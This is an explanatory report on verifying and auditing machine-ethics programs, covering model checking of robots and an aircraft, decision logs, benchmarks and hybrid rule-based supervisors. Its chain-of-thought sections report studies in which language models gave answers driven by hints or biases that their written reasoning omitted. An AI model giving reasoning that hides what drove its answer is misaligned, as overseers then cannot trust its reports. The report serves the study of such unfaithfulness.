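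## How can one check that the program carries out the framework?

Running a car's planner on a set of dangerous scenes shows what it does in those scenes, but it may still go wrong in others. A program may depart from its specification, as Jeremy would if a rounding error broke a tie. Checking for this is called verification. The specification may also fail to capture what people meant, as GenEth's four-case principle did when it left a driver in control with a person in front of the car. Checking for that is called validation.

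Faulty specifications probably do more damage than coding errors. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) cites research by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the claim that most serious errors in such systems come from flawed requirements.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a faulty specification from their own work. They had a smart home apply the doctrine of double effect, using the same but-for test as HERA. In their example, a fire breaks out at night, and the home can turn on the lights, start an evacuation, do both or do neither. People get out only if the home starts an evacuation and they can see. Having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10.

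The designers expected the home to turn on the lights and evacuate, for a total of 9, but the program forbade it. If "lights on" is set to false, nobody can see, so nobody leaves and nobody is safe. Turning on the lights is therefore a bad means to a good end, which the doctrine prohibits.

The program had applied the doctrine correctly, so comparing its code with the doctrine would not have revealed a fault. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that a framework can need further checking even after the people it affects have approved its rules and values, though some designers disagree. Every line of the model looks like common sense, and few people would notice from reading it that the home can fail to evacuate during a fire at night. A better check is to write down the expected result, "if there is a fire, the home evacuates", and test it against every combination of background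 facts, which would reveal the failure.

Dennis and Fisher could not at first agree with their colleagues on a repair. They now lean towards listing the use of electricity as a separate result of the lights being on, and attaching the −1 to that result. Electricity use then becomes a side effect, because people could still see if the lights used no electricity. But a modeller who separates the man's death from his position on the track can use the same argument to permit pushing him off the footbridge, so anyone who accepts the repair for the house needs a reason to reject it for the bridge.

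The repair also wouldn't be enough for the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print. Double effect requires the agent to intend some good result. The model lists only two intended results, the lights being on and people leaving the house, and gives neither a positive value. It gives people being safe a value of 10 but doesn't list it as intended, so the evacuation would still fail this requirement.

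### Trying every combination of beliefs

Model checking tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a program, or of a model of the program. If the property fails in any run, the checker can report that run, which shows the programmer where to look.

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues mostly apply it to BDI agents, programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's information about the world, which may be wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Rules determine what the program does based on all three.

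Dennis's *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning* gives the example of a robot with two rules, "if you believe there is an obstacle, stop" and "if you believe there is a path, follow it". The robot can believe there is an obstacle, a path, both or neither. The property to check is that it tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. If the program carries out the first rule that applies, and the stopping rule comes first, the property holds in all four cases. If a programmer swaps the rules, the property fails when the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path. A test that never combined the two beliefs would miss this mistake.

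Model checking works best when the decision-making part of the program is small and uses explicit rules. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) therefore recommends leaving important choices to such a component, even if the rest of the machine works differently. With some agent languages, the checker can examine the same code the machine will run. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that developers could translate the properties being checked into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic could judge whether they are the right ones.

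### An aircraft that must land

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft. Its policy ranks harming people as worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. To compare two plans, the program ignores the principles that both violate and selects the plan whose worst remaining violation is less serious. If these are equally serious, it selects the plan with fewer violations.

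In an emergency, the aircraft might be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with power lines or in a field with people in it. The researchers checked its choices in three ways:

- They left the plans abstract and tried every combination of violated principles, to confirm that the aircraft always chose the least unethical plan.
- They fixed the consequences of each landing site and varied which sites were available, to confirm, for example, that the aircraft used the road only if there was no field to land in.
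- They fixed the plans and consequences and varied whether each plan succeeded, again checking for the least unethical choice.

Varying the landing sites partly tests the policy itself. If a designer had accidentally ranked property above people, the aircraft would still pass the abstract check, because it would choose the least unethical plan according to that ranking. But it would fail a check that it lands among people only as a last resort.

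Other faults in the policy would be harder to notice. The rule as described treats a plan that endangers one person and a plan that endangers fifty as equally bad, because both violate the principle against harming people. The aircraft could therefore choose the crowded field and still satisfy every property about the ranking.

The agent also uses this policy only in exceptional circumstances. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the designers assumed that earlier testing or verification had ensured the agent's ordinary behaviour was ethical. The proof about the policy therefore doesn't cover cases where the aircraft fails to recognise an emergency.

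### A robot that predicts what will happen

Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu built a robot in 2014 that simulates its available actions before choosing one. It has to reach a target without falling into a hole, and keep people out of the hole if it can. It normally avoids collisions, but it may move into someone's path to make them turn away.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the decision-making part so that they could check it. The program works in four steps:

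1. It simulates each available action and records what would happen to the humans and the robot.
2. It converts each outcome to a score. Winfield's group suggested 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole.
3. It keeps only the actions with the lowest score for the humans, and from those keeps only the ones with the lowest score for the robot.
4. From what remains, the robot picks the action that brings it closest to its target.

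The human's score is 10 if the robot would walk to the target and leave the human to fall in, and 4 if it would block the way and cause only a collision. The robot therefore blocks the way, even though it will collide too.

To check this part by itself, the researchers replaced the simulator with a program that supplied every possible set of predictions. Each of four abstract actions could have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision and robot in a collision. That makes 16 yes-or-no values, which can be combined in 65,536 ways.

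The main property they proved is that if the program selects an action that it predicts will end with the human in the hole, it predicts the same for every other action. They proved similar properties for the other outcomes. For example, if the program selects an action that it predicts will put the robot in the hole, it predicts that every other action would put the human or the robot in the hole or involve the human in a collision.

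The researchers also checked the whole robot in a simulated five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Winfield's group had already tried the original version on small physical robots, with other robots in place of the humans.

| Question | How the researchers checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program choose the least bad predicted outcome? | every combination of predictions | yes |
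| Does the robot reach its target? | every run in the grid | yes |
| Do both humans stay out of the hole? | every run in the grid | no; the second human falls in with a probability of about 72% |
| Can the robot divert one "human"? | trials with physical robots | yes, every time |
| Can it rescue two? | trials with physical robots | at least one in about 58% of runs, both in 9% |

The second human usually fell into the hole even though the decision rule was correct. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the safe square nearest its target, which put the hole between the robot and the second human. The program simulates only one action at a time, so it can't detect that a harmless move now will leave the robot unable to help later.

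For the grid, the researchers also proved that a human doesn't fall in if the robot believes the human is in danger and believes it has a safe path to them. The printed formula for this property shows how easily a specification can go wrong, because its brackets make "always" apply only to the condition. Read strictly, it means that the human never falls in if the robot believes at every moment that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path. But the humans start at a safe distance, so no run meets that condition, and the formula would be true even if the robot did nothing. The explanation in words correctly applies "always" to the whole sentence, and the version that the checker used may do so too.

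### Why a wrong prediction escapes the proof

The proof about the decision rule covers only the outcomes that the program predicts. Suppose the simulator predicts that a human will stop at the edge of the hole, so the robot carries on to its target, but the human falls in. The property still holds, because the program never selected an action that it predicted would lead to the fall. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator limits how well the system can perform.

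Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, tested a later version with two small humanoid NAO robots. One played the human, and the other followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which require a robot to protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order of priority. The researchers chose these laws because they are familiar and simple, not because they consider them a good code of ethics. If every proposed task would let the human get too close to danger, a planning module suggests places where the robot could block the human's way.

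Its simulator assumes that the human walks in a straight line towards an object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous and stops within half a metre of the robot. These assumptions suited the experiment because the researchers had programmed the second robot to behave that way, but a real person might step around the robot instead of stopping.

For the proof, the researchers gave the decision module two or three tasks at a time. For each pair, the checker tried all three possibilities under a given law: the first task is better, the second is better, or neither is. They proved, for example, that the robot selects a task that violates the law of self-protection only if every other task violates a higher law. The proof also requires these comparisons to be consistent. If task 1 beats task 2, task 2 beats task 3 and task 3 beats task 1, there is no best task and the robot's selection rule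 doesn't apply. Bremner and colleagues argue informally in a supplement that real distances can't produce such a cycle.

The checker received these comparisons as inputs and never calculated a distance itself, so it would not detect an error in the calculation. The paper contains such an error. It correctly explains that the robot should prefer a task that leaves the human farther from danger, but its printed formula reverses this preference. With the experiment's threshold of 1.5 metres, the formula ranks a task that leaves the human 0.5 metres from danger above one that leaves the human 2 metres away. The robot's code is presumably right, because the robot avoided the dangerous object when protecting itself. But a programmer who copied the formula could build a robot that led people towards danger and still passed the same model check.

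The checker also examined a Java model of the decision module, while the robot ran the original Python code. Although software produced the model automatically, a translation error could mean that the proof holds for the model but not the robot. Bremner and colleagues recommend developing a checker that examines the Python code directly.

The trials covered some of what the proof left out, including the cameras, the distance calculations and the robots' movements. But the researchers report only one trial of each experiment, which they describe as representative of several, and the arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and held two objects. This is enough to show that the parts can work together, but not to estimate how often they would fail.

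### Finding the reasons for one decision

A proof covers every decision of a certain kind, but a patient or an accident investigator usually wants to know about a single decision. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* (2019) presents a method for HERA that finds the reasons for a judgement in the same formulas the program uses to reach it, so nobody has to compose an explanation afterwards.

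A set of facts is a sufficient reason for the program's verdict if it guarantees that verdict whatever the other facts are, and no smaller part of the set would do so. A condition is a necessary reason if the program could not have reached the verdict without it.

Suppose a program withholds a drug if the patient is allergic to it, or if she is competent and refuses it. Ana is allergic to the drug, competent and refuses it. An obvious way to find out which of these facts affected the decision is a sensitivity analysis that changes one fact at a time.

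| Change to Ana's record | Verdict |
|---|---|
| None | withhold |
| She is not competent | withhold |
| She accepts the drug | withhold |
| She is not allergic | withhold |
| She accepts the drug and is not allergic | give |

The verdict has two sufficient reasons: Ana's allergy, and her competence together with her refusal. Because either is enough, no single change affects the verdict, and this test makes it seem that none of the facts mattered. The necessary reasons are "she is competent or allergic" and "she refuses or is allergic".

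The difference matters to anyone who wants to contest the decision. If the program reported only the allergy, a doctor might order a test, find that Ana isn't allergic and be surprised when the verdict stayed the same. Once the record is corrected, her competence and her refusal each become necessary for the verdict, so changing either one reverses it.

Finding every sufficient reason can take a lot of computing. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are over a million sets of facts to consider, though good algorithms can skip many of them. A program also has to leave out impossible cases, such as an unconscious patient who is now refusing treatment. These reasons explain only how the program got from its inputs to its verdict, so if someone wrongly recorded Ana as competent, her competence will still appear among them.

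### What a log must contain

To replay a decision, an investigator has to give the same inputs to the same program and get the same output. The log therefore needs to contain:

- the inputs as the program received them, with the time of each and any sensor data behind them;
- every option that the program considered, including those it rejected;
- the predictions, scores and other intermediate values for each option;
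- the version of the program and all its weights, thresholds and rankings;
- any random numbers it used, and the order of the options if that could break a tie;
- the rule that applied, the output, and what the machine or the staff then did.

Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a recorder of this kind for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), modelled on aircraft flight recorders. Bremner and colleagues built one into their NAO robot. This recorder logs the positions of the robots and objects, the tasks evaluated, the scores for each task, the program's beliefs and the rules it applied, with a time for each entry.

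The list of recorded items doesn't mention the thresholds, which stayed the same throughout the experiments, but a robot in ordinary use might receive updates that change them. Suppose one task obeys an order but leaves the human 1.6 metres from danger, while another disobeys the order but leaves the human 2.4 metres away. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, both tasks are safe enough and the robot obeys. With a threshold of 2 metres, only the second is safe enough and the robot disobeys. An investigator who had every position and score but the wrong threshold would replay the decision and get the opposite result.

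A log can also expose the wrong predictions that a proof does not detect. If it contains the path the simulator predicted for the human and the path the human took, an investigator can compare them. This works only if somebody outside the company can read the log. Bremner and colleagues note that some partly autonomous vehicles already record such data, but that manufacturers have let only their own experts examine it.

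IEEE 7001, a standard published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in 2022, covers the transparency of autonomous systems. It defines separate levels of transparency for groups such as users, members of the public and accident investigators, because a user may not understand a record that helps an investigator. A company can use the levels to specify how transparent a new system should be, or to assess an existing one.

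Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. High-risk systems include software that triages emergency patients. Companies will generally have to keep the logs for at least six months.

These duties don't apply yet. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

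Article 12 gives a detailed list of log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. For other high-risk systems, it describes what the logs are for and is less specific about their contents. A hospital's triage program might therefore comply with the Act and still not record enough to replay a decision. A hospital that wants to replay decisions should require the full list in its contract with the supplier.

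### Questions that no program can always answer

Some failures would remain even with a perfect specification and complete logs. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) construct a version of the trolley problem in which one choice is clearly better but no algorithm can always find it.

The argument relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose one could. A programmer could then write a second program that runs this checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. The second program would run forever if the result is "stops" and stop if the result is "runs forever", so the checker would be wrong either way.

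In a simplified example of how the halting problem could affect a moral choice, a computer controls a trolley's brakes and will release them if its program ever stops. A robot should divert the trolley only if the brakes will eventually be released. Whether that will happen is determined in advance, so there is a right choice in principle. But to choose correctly whatever program the computer was running, the robot would have to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

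Englert and colleagues admit that their situation is artificial. Real robots can also choose cautiously when they can't work out the answer. But the same mathematics limits auditors, because no checking program can determine, for every program and every property of its behaviour, whether the property holds.

The model checks above avoid this limit because the researchers made the number of cases finite. Bremner and colleagues replaced numerical scores with comparisons partly because arbitrary numbers can make the search infinite or too large to finish. Even a finite search can quickly become impractical. The check of the robot's decision rule would have had about a million combinations with five abstract actions instead of four, and about a trillion with ten, although a checker can sometimes treat many combinations as one.

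Researchers have also tried to verify programs that handle matters of degree rather than yes-or-no facts. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) represents such a program as a Petri net, a diagram with exact mathematical rules for moving from one state to another.

### Scoring many decisions

Some faults appear only when an auditor compares many decisions. For example, each refusal of treatment might look reasonable by itself, while the program refuses older patients far more often than younger ones with the same needs. Mökander and colleagues distinguish between audits of a program's code, audits of the rationale behind its decisions, and impact audits, which examine the effects of its outputs. They recommend combining them.

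In *Decisional value scores*, Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024) propose a way to summarise such evidence. An auditor chooses an ethical standard and scores each decision by how well it meets that standard. The auditor can then report the individual scores, their total, their average, or the proportion of decisions that met the standard.

Reporting failures as a proportion or as a total can change which program looks better. Suppose one hospital program makes 200 recommendations and overrides a competent refusal in 10 of them, while another makes 1,000 and does so in 20. The second program has the lower failure rate, 2% compared with 5%, but it has wronged twice as many patients. A hospital choosing a program needs the proportion, while a regulator deciding which program to investigate first may care more about the total.

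To calculate these scores, the auditor must also decide what counts as one decision. Bremner's robot reconsiders its task about once a second. Suppose it walks the wrong way for the first 10 seconds of a 100-second trial, and the human reaches the danger as a result. The robot scores 90% if each reconsideration counts as a decision, but zero if the whole trial counts as one. The programmers who coded speed limits faced the same problem when several readings in a row were above the limit.

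Waters and colleagues accept that different applications will need different ways of counting decisions, but warn that comparing two systems is unlikely to mean much unless the auditor counts both in the same way. The scores also depend on the standard the auditor applies. For example, an auditor who judged the smart home only by whether it followed the doctrine of double effect would give it full marks for staying shut during the fire.

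Researchers in machine ethics have not agreed on a standard for evaluating programs or a method of counting the results. A survey by Zhong and colleagues found that many researchers invent their own criteria, and that the problems they test are often too different to compare. Some groups have published collections of dilemmas and simulated environments for others to use, but few had adopted them by the time of the survey. Nearly half of the surveyed papers on top-down systems, whose rules should be the easiest to check, reported no evaluation at all. Zhong and colleagues think this may be mainly because many of the designs were never complete enough to run.

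## Can a language model's written reasoning serve as the trace?

Most of the programs described so far need somebody to turn a case into ratings, formulas or variables before they can run. A language model, a neural network trained to produce text, does not need this step. For example, a nurse can describe a patient's refusal in her own words and get back a recommendation with several paragraphs of reasons. Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought, and developers now train "reasoning models" to write a lot of it. If this text accurately recorded how the model reached its answer, it would be a trace that anyone could read.

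### Why written steps can differ from the computation

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. To choose each one, it passes all the text so far through many layers of arithmetic. That text includes the user's question and any chain of thought the model has already written, so writing out steps can help it reach a better answer. But the question can still affect the answer directly, and nothing restricts the model to the considerations it has written down. By contrast, Jeremy's formula uses only the numbers in its table, so its totals can't depend on anything else.

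Suppose a doctor asks a model whether to respect a competent patient's refusal of treatment and mentions that the consultant favours treatment. The model recommends treatment and supports this with four sensible paragraphs about benefit and capacity. When the doctor deletes the remark about the consultant and asks again, the model recommends respecting the refusal, again in four sensible paragraphs. The remark decided the recommendation, but neither answer mentions the consultant, so nobody could discover this by reading either one.

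According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested for this kind of influence in 2023 by adding biasing features to prompts, such as a suggestion that a wrong answer was right, or by reordering multiple-choice options. These changes could alter a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on newer models in 2025. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that in both studies the models often based their answers on a hint that their reasoning didn't mention.

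Reasoning models may write more faithful reasoning than other models do. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which three of them, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable models without reasoning training. But the experiment used only one kind of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and one set of exam-style questions.

A hint test gives stronger evidence when the model fails it. If the hint changes the answer but the written reasoning leaves it out, the written reasoning is incomplete. If the written reasoning mentions the hint, the experimenter has ruled out only one hidden influence, and a real case could contain many others that nobody thought to test.

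### When the answer depends on the text

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with Claude models, in four main ways:

- They cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer at once. If the answer stayed the same, the model may not have needed the rest.
- They inserted a mistake. If the model was relying on the steps, the mistake should have affected its answer.
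- They reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning, which should have left the answer alone.
- They replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer survived, the content of the reasoning had made no difference.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* summarises the results as evidence that written reasoning may be unfaithful, especially in larger models. It also cites Boppana and colleagues (2026), who found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If a model gives the same answer without the written reasoning, that doesn't prove the reasoning was false, because the network might have gone through similar steps without writing them down. But in that case the written steps didn't produce the answer, and a reader can't tell how closely they resemble the steps that did.

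More encouragingly, two groups noted in 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well. This makes sense for a long calculation, because a model that can't do it all at once has to write down the intermediate results and use them. The finding is less reassuring for a short moral dilemma with two options, because a model can usually pick one without writing anything first.

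The strongest evidence that written reasoning matters in moral cases comes from the study *MoReBench* (2025). Experts wrote two arguments of about 500 words for each of 30 dilemmas, one for each possible action. The researchers first recorded which action a model chose after its own reasoning. They then replaced that reasoning with an expert's argument for either the same action or the other one, and recorded the choice again.

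| Model, as the results table labels it | Changed its choice after an expert's case for the same action | Changed its choice after an expert's case for the other action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 2.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1.3% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.6% | 92.3% |

The second row may be mislabeled, since the third model was a small Qwen model according to the text. Either way, the difference between the columns is far too large to be due to chance, so the text in the reasoning space strongly affected the choice.

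*MoReBench* concludes that chains of thought are "likely faithful" in its moral cases, which is a stronger claim than its experiment supports. Each inserted text argued for one action throughout, so a model could have followed the conclusion and ignored the steps. The experiment also can't show that a model's own reasoning mentions everything that influenced it. In the invented example above, the consultant's opinion could have led the model to write four paragraphs in favour of treatment, and those paragraphs could then have led to the recommendation. Replacing the paragraphs would change the answer even though they never mentioned the consultant's opinion.

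Some researchers are trying to compare a model's written reasoning with the network's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how meaning develops through the network's layers as the model writes, based on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow different paths. To use such a method, a hospital would need access to the network's internal activity, which many commercial suppliers don't provide.

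### Grading moral reasoning

*MoReBench* is mainly a benchmark that grades the quality of moral reasoning. It contains 1,000 scenarios, some about advising a person and others about an AI system acting by itself. Experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning about each scenario (23,018 in all), such as identifying a particular person the decision affects. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). A language model judges whether a piece of reasoning meets each one.

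A model's score is the weight of the criteria it gets right as a percentage of the total weight, ignoring minus signs. It gets a negative criterion right by avoiding what the criterion describes. Suppose a scenario had only three criteria: mention the patient's wishes (+3), suggest a compromise (+2) and recommend something illegal (−3). Reasoning that mentions the wishes, suggests no compromise and recommends nothing illegal scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. The formula printed in the paper, read literally, instead gives a higher score to reasoning that does recommend something illegal. The published scores fit the calculation above, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

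The models all date from 2025, so their ranking is probably out of date, but the five results still show what the benchmark measures.

| Model | Reasoning | Reasoning, adjusted for length | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 70.3 | 19.0 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.5 | 28.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.3 | 15.7 | 73.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50.9 | 40.0 | 65.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.1 | 13.3 | 74.3 |

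The length adjustment multiplies the score by 1,000 and divides it by the average number of characters. It moves Claude Opus 4.1 from fourth place among these five to first. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, so some adjustment is reasonable, but this one halves the score if the text is twice as long.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning scored 36.1 and its final answers 74.3. One likely cause of the gap is that companies such as Google and OpenAI tend to release a generated summary instead of the model's actual reasoning. The published example from a related Gemini model consists largely of remarks that the model is weighing the options or refining its approach. An auditor given such a summary would have to trust both the summary and the reasoning behind it.

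On average, the models' reasoning satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. The 81% overstates how well the models reason, because reasoning with very little content also avoids harmful advice. Weighing is the step that the Markkula Center's framework leaves to the user and that GenEth and METHAD had to learn.

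In a separate set of 150 scenarios, models had to reason within a particular moral theory. They scored highest with Kant's ethics (65.9) and Bentham's utilitarianism (64.8), and lower with Aristotle's virtue ethics (58.0). Users therefore can't assume that a model will follow every theory equally well when instructed to.

A high score on the benchmark doesn't show that the model reached its answer through the reasoning it wrote down. The benchmark grades only the content of the text, so a model that picked an answer first and then wrote an excellent defence of it would still score well.

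Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, tried to test whether models' moral reasons match their choices. They collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six well-known dilemmas. Other language models assigned each response to one of Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of the responses fell in the top two stages, compared with about 20% for people. The stage of a model's reasons was fairly closely associated with its choice (0.61, where 0 is no association and 1 is perfect association). But some models regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers considered more typical of lower stages.

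Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch a logical incoherence, but the evidence for it is weak. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices. In one of the dilemmas, a man can't afford the drug that would save his wife, and people can give high-stage or low-stage reasons for either stealing it or not. Even a perfect match would not show that the reasons were faithful, since a justification written after the decision would also fit it.

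Asking a model to think for longer doesn't solve the problem either. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit deliberation made moral verdicts only slightly more stable.

### ChatGPT and METHAD

Meier compares language models with METHAD, the medical ethics adviser he helped build. His evidence about ChatGPT comes from a single case that Vasiliki Rahimzadeh and colleagues gave it in 2023. In that case, a woman in labour at 36 weeks refuses a caesarean section, which an obstetrician has decided she needs because of a complication that could endanger her and the baby.

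| | ChatGPT in the 2023 test | METHAD |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a description in ordinary language | up to 20 values on a form |
| Output | a paragraph on each of the four principles | a number from 0 to 1 |
| Recommendation | none | for or against the treatment |
| What a user can inspect | the written reasons | the named nodes and the weights between them |

ChatGPT wrote sensibly about beneficence and justice but, according to Meier, made serious mistakes about the other two principles. It repeatedly confused what the patient wanted with what was medically advisable. Its answer also implied that overriding her refusal is ethically the same whether the refusal endangers only her or her baby too. Meier thinks only the danger to the baby could justify overriding her, so he reads the answer as failing to respect patients such as Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood.

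METHAD also got refusals wrong at first, but its designers could trace the error to its training cases and add better ones. A reader of ChatGPT's four paragraphs can see that the answer was confused but not what in the model caused the confusion, and correcting the paragraphs would not have changed the model.

One test of an early model is weak evidence of how good language models are at medical ethics now. Meier accepts that other models and later versions may not share its faults. He also has no score for ChatGPT to compare with METHAD's 75% agreement with ethicists. His point about inspection has held up better because it depends on the kind of system, not on how well a particular version performs.

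Meier's ideal adviser would give a definite number and explain it in words. A chatbot's justification for METHAD's 0.13 would come from a separate process, so it might mention considerations that didn't affect the number. A faithful justification would have to be derived from METHAD's own nodes and weights.

### GRACE, a rule-based supervisor for a language model

A hybrid design divides the work. A language model handles ordinary language, and a symbolic part, which applies explicit rules, determines what is permitted. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a design with three modules:

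1. The moral module picks out the morally relevant facts in a message and applies a set of rules to them. It uses Horty's default logic, in which stronger rules defeat weaker ones. Its output is a list of permitted kinds of action, such as "protect the patient's data".
2. The decision-making module, which can be a language model, chooses a specific action of a permitted kind.
3. The guard checks that action and blocks it if it is not of a permitted kind.

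A person or committee, called the moral advisor, can object to what the system did. The advisor must state what the system should have done and why, so that the moral module can turn the objection into a new rule.

Jahn and colleagues illustrate the design with an imaginary AI therapist that starts with two rules. Rule 1 is to protect private data. Rule 2, which takes priority, is to follow the patient's explicit wishes. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is private, so rule 1 applies, and he has expressed no wish, so rule 2 doesn't. The only permitted kind of action is to protect his location. The therapist can't tell the emergency services where he is, so it does nothing, and the guard approves because doing nothing reveals no private data.

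This is a terrible result, but the trace shows exactly how it came about. The advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The moral module adds this duty as rule 3 and gives it priority over every rule that applied in the case, which was only rule 1.

Next, the patient sends the same message and adds that he does not want anyone to intervene. All three rules now apply. Rule 3 defeats rule 1, so his privacy no longer prevents a report. But rules 2 and 3 conflict, and neither has priority because rule 2 did not apply when the advisor made the objection. The moral module therefore permits the therapist either to report the risk or to respect the patient's wish.

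The language model makes the final choice. In the example, it decides to call for help, and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. The model could also have left the patient alone without breaking a rule, so the most important decision in the example happens in the part of the system with no faithful trace. The advisor could give rule 3 priority over rule 2, but the therapist would then have to report every foreseeable harm, however minor, against the patient's wishes, unless someone defined "harm" more narrowly. Sending unresolved conflicts to a person would be a safer general policy.

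Jahn and colleagues report no measurements. They mention two early implementations, one for language models, and plan to test how reliably the full system follows its rules and how much the rules reduce its performance.

### Checking the reasons for a benefits decision

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, use a hybrid to check decisions that an agency has already made. They apply it to CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends someone's benefits, it must send a notice that explains why. Their system tests whether the explanation fits the law:

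1. A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each eligibility rule into a logical formula, which the system stores with a citation.
2. The same model translates the county's explanation into a formula with the same vocabulary.
3. The system takes the facts, such as income and household size, from the record of an appeal hearing.
4. A solver, a program that looks for a way to make a set of statements all true together, tests the rules, the explanation, the facts and the decision.

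If the solver finds no such way, it returns a small set of rules that conflict with the rest, and the citations show which parts of the law are involved.

In the worked example, a man in San Diego earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, for a total of $2,678.41. The county ended his food benefits because his income was over the limit for a household of one. The solver found this decision consistent. When the researchers changed only the decision, to "eligible", the solver found a conflict and identified the income rule as the source.

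They did the same with 50 cases, running each one with the real decision and with the opposite one. The last column of the table gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well the solver named the right provision. The score falls if the solver misses that provision or names others as well.

| Type of rule | Correct results | Naming the right provision |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
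| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the solver consistently included the right provision. If so, its score of 0.51 in income cases means that it typically named about two irrelevant provisions for each relevant one. A claimant's lawyer could use a list of three, but it would take some work.

The results on consistency are less impressive than they look, because the researchers created the conflicts in their main test by reversing the decision. This produces contradictions such as "your income is over the limit, so you are eligible," which few officials would send. Real notices are more likely to apply an outdated limit or overlook an exemption, and the researchers did not insert errors like these. They nonetheless claim that the method finds violations in explanations that seem reasonable to human readers.

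Consistency is also a weak standard. Suppose a county ended someone's benefits because she owns a bicycle. If the only rule in the system is that people over the income limit are ineligible, the solver finds no conflict with the county's decision. A stronger test would leave out the county's explanation and check whether the law and the facts rule out the opposite decision. In the bicycle case they don't, so the test would show that the rule doesn't support the decision.

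### Faultless logic applied to the wrong facts

The San Diego case shows how a wrong fact could get past the solver. The system's file gives the man's income limit as $2,082, but the county's calculation used $1,354. Both figures appear in the hearing record because the higher limit applies to households with a special status. His income was over both, so the result was the same. For someone with an income of $1,700, the solver would accept or reject the county's explanation depending on which figure the system had extracted, and its logic would be valid either way.

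Using the same language model to translate both the law and the explanation creates another risk. The two formulas in the example are identical, which should happen if the county understood the law correctly but could also happen if the model misread both texts in the same way. A second model or a lawyer could translate one of the texts independently.

GRACE can make the same kind of error. In the example, the patient says plainly that he will hurt himself. Another patient might write only that he has given away his dog and won't need next week's appointment. If the moral module does not recognise this as a risk of harm, rule 3 never applies. The guard won't catch the mistake, because it checks the action against the moral module's list of permitted actions. Jahn and colleagues assume that the module extracts the relevant facts and do not test how well it does so.

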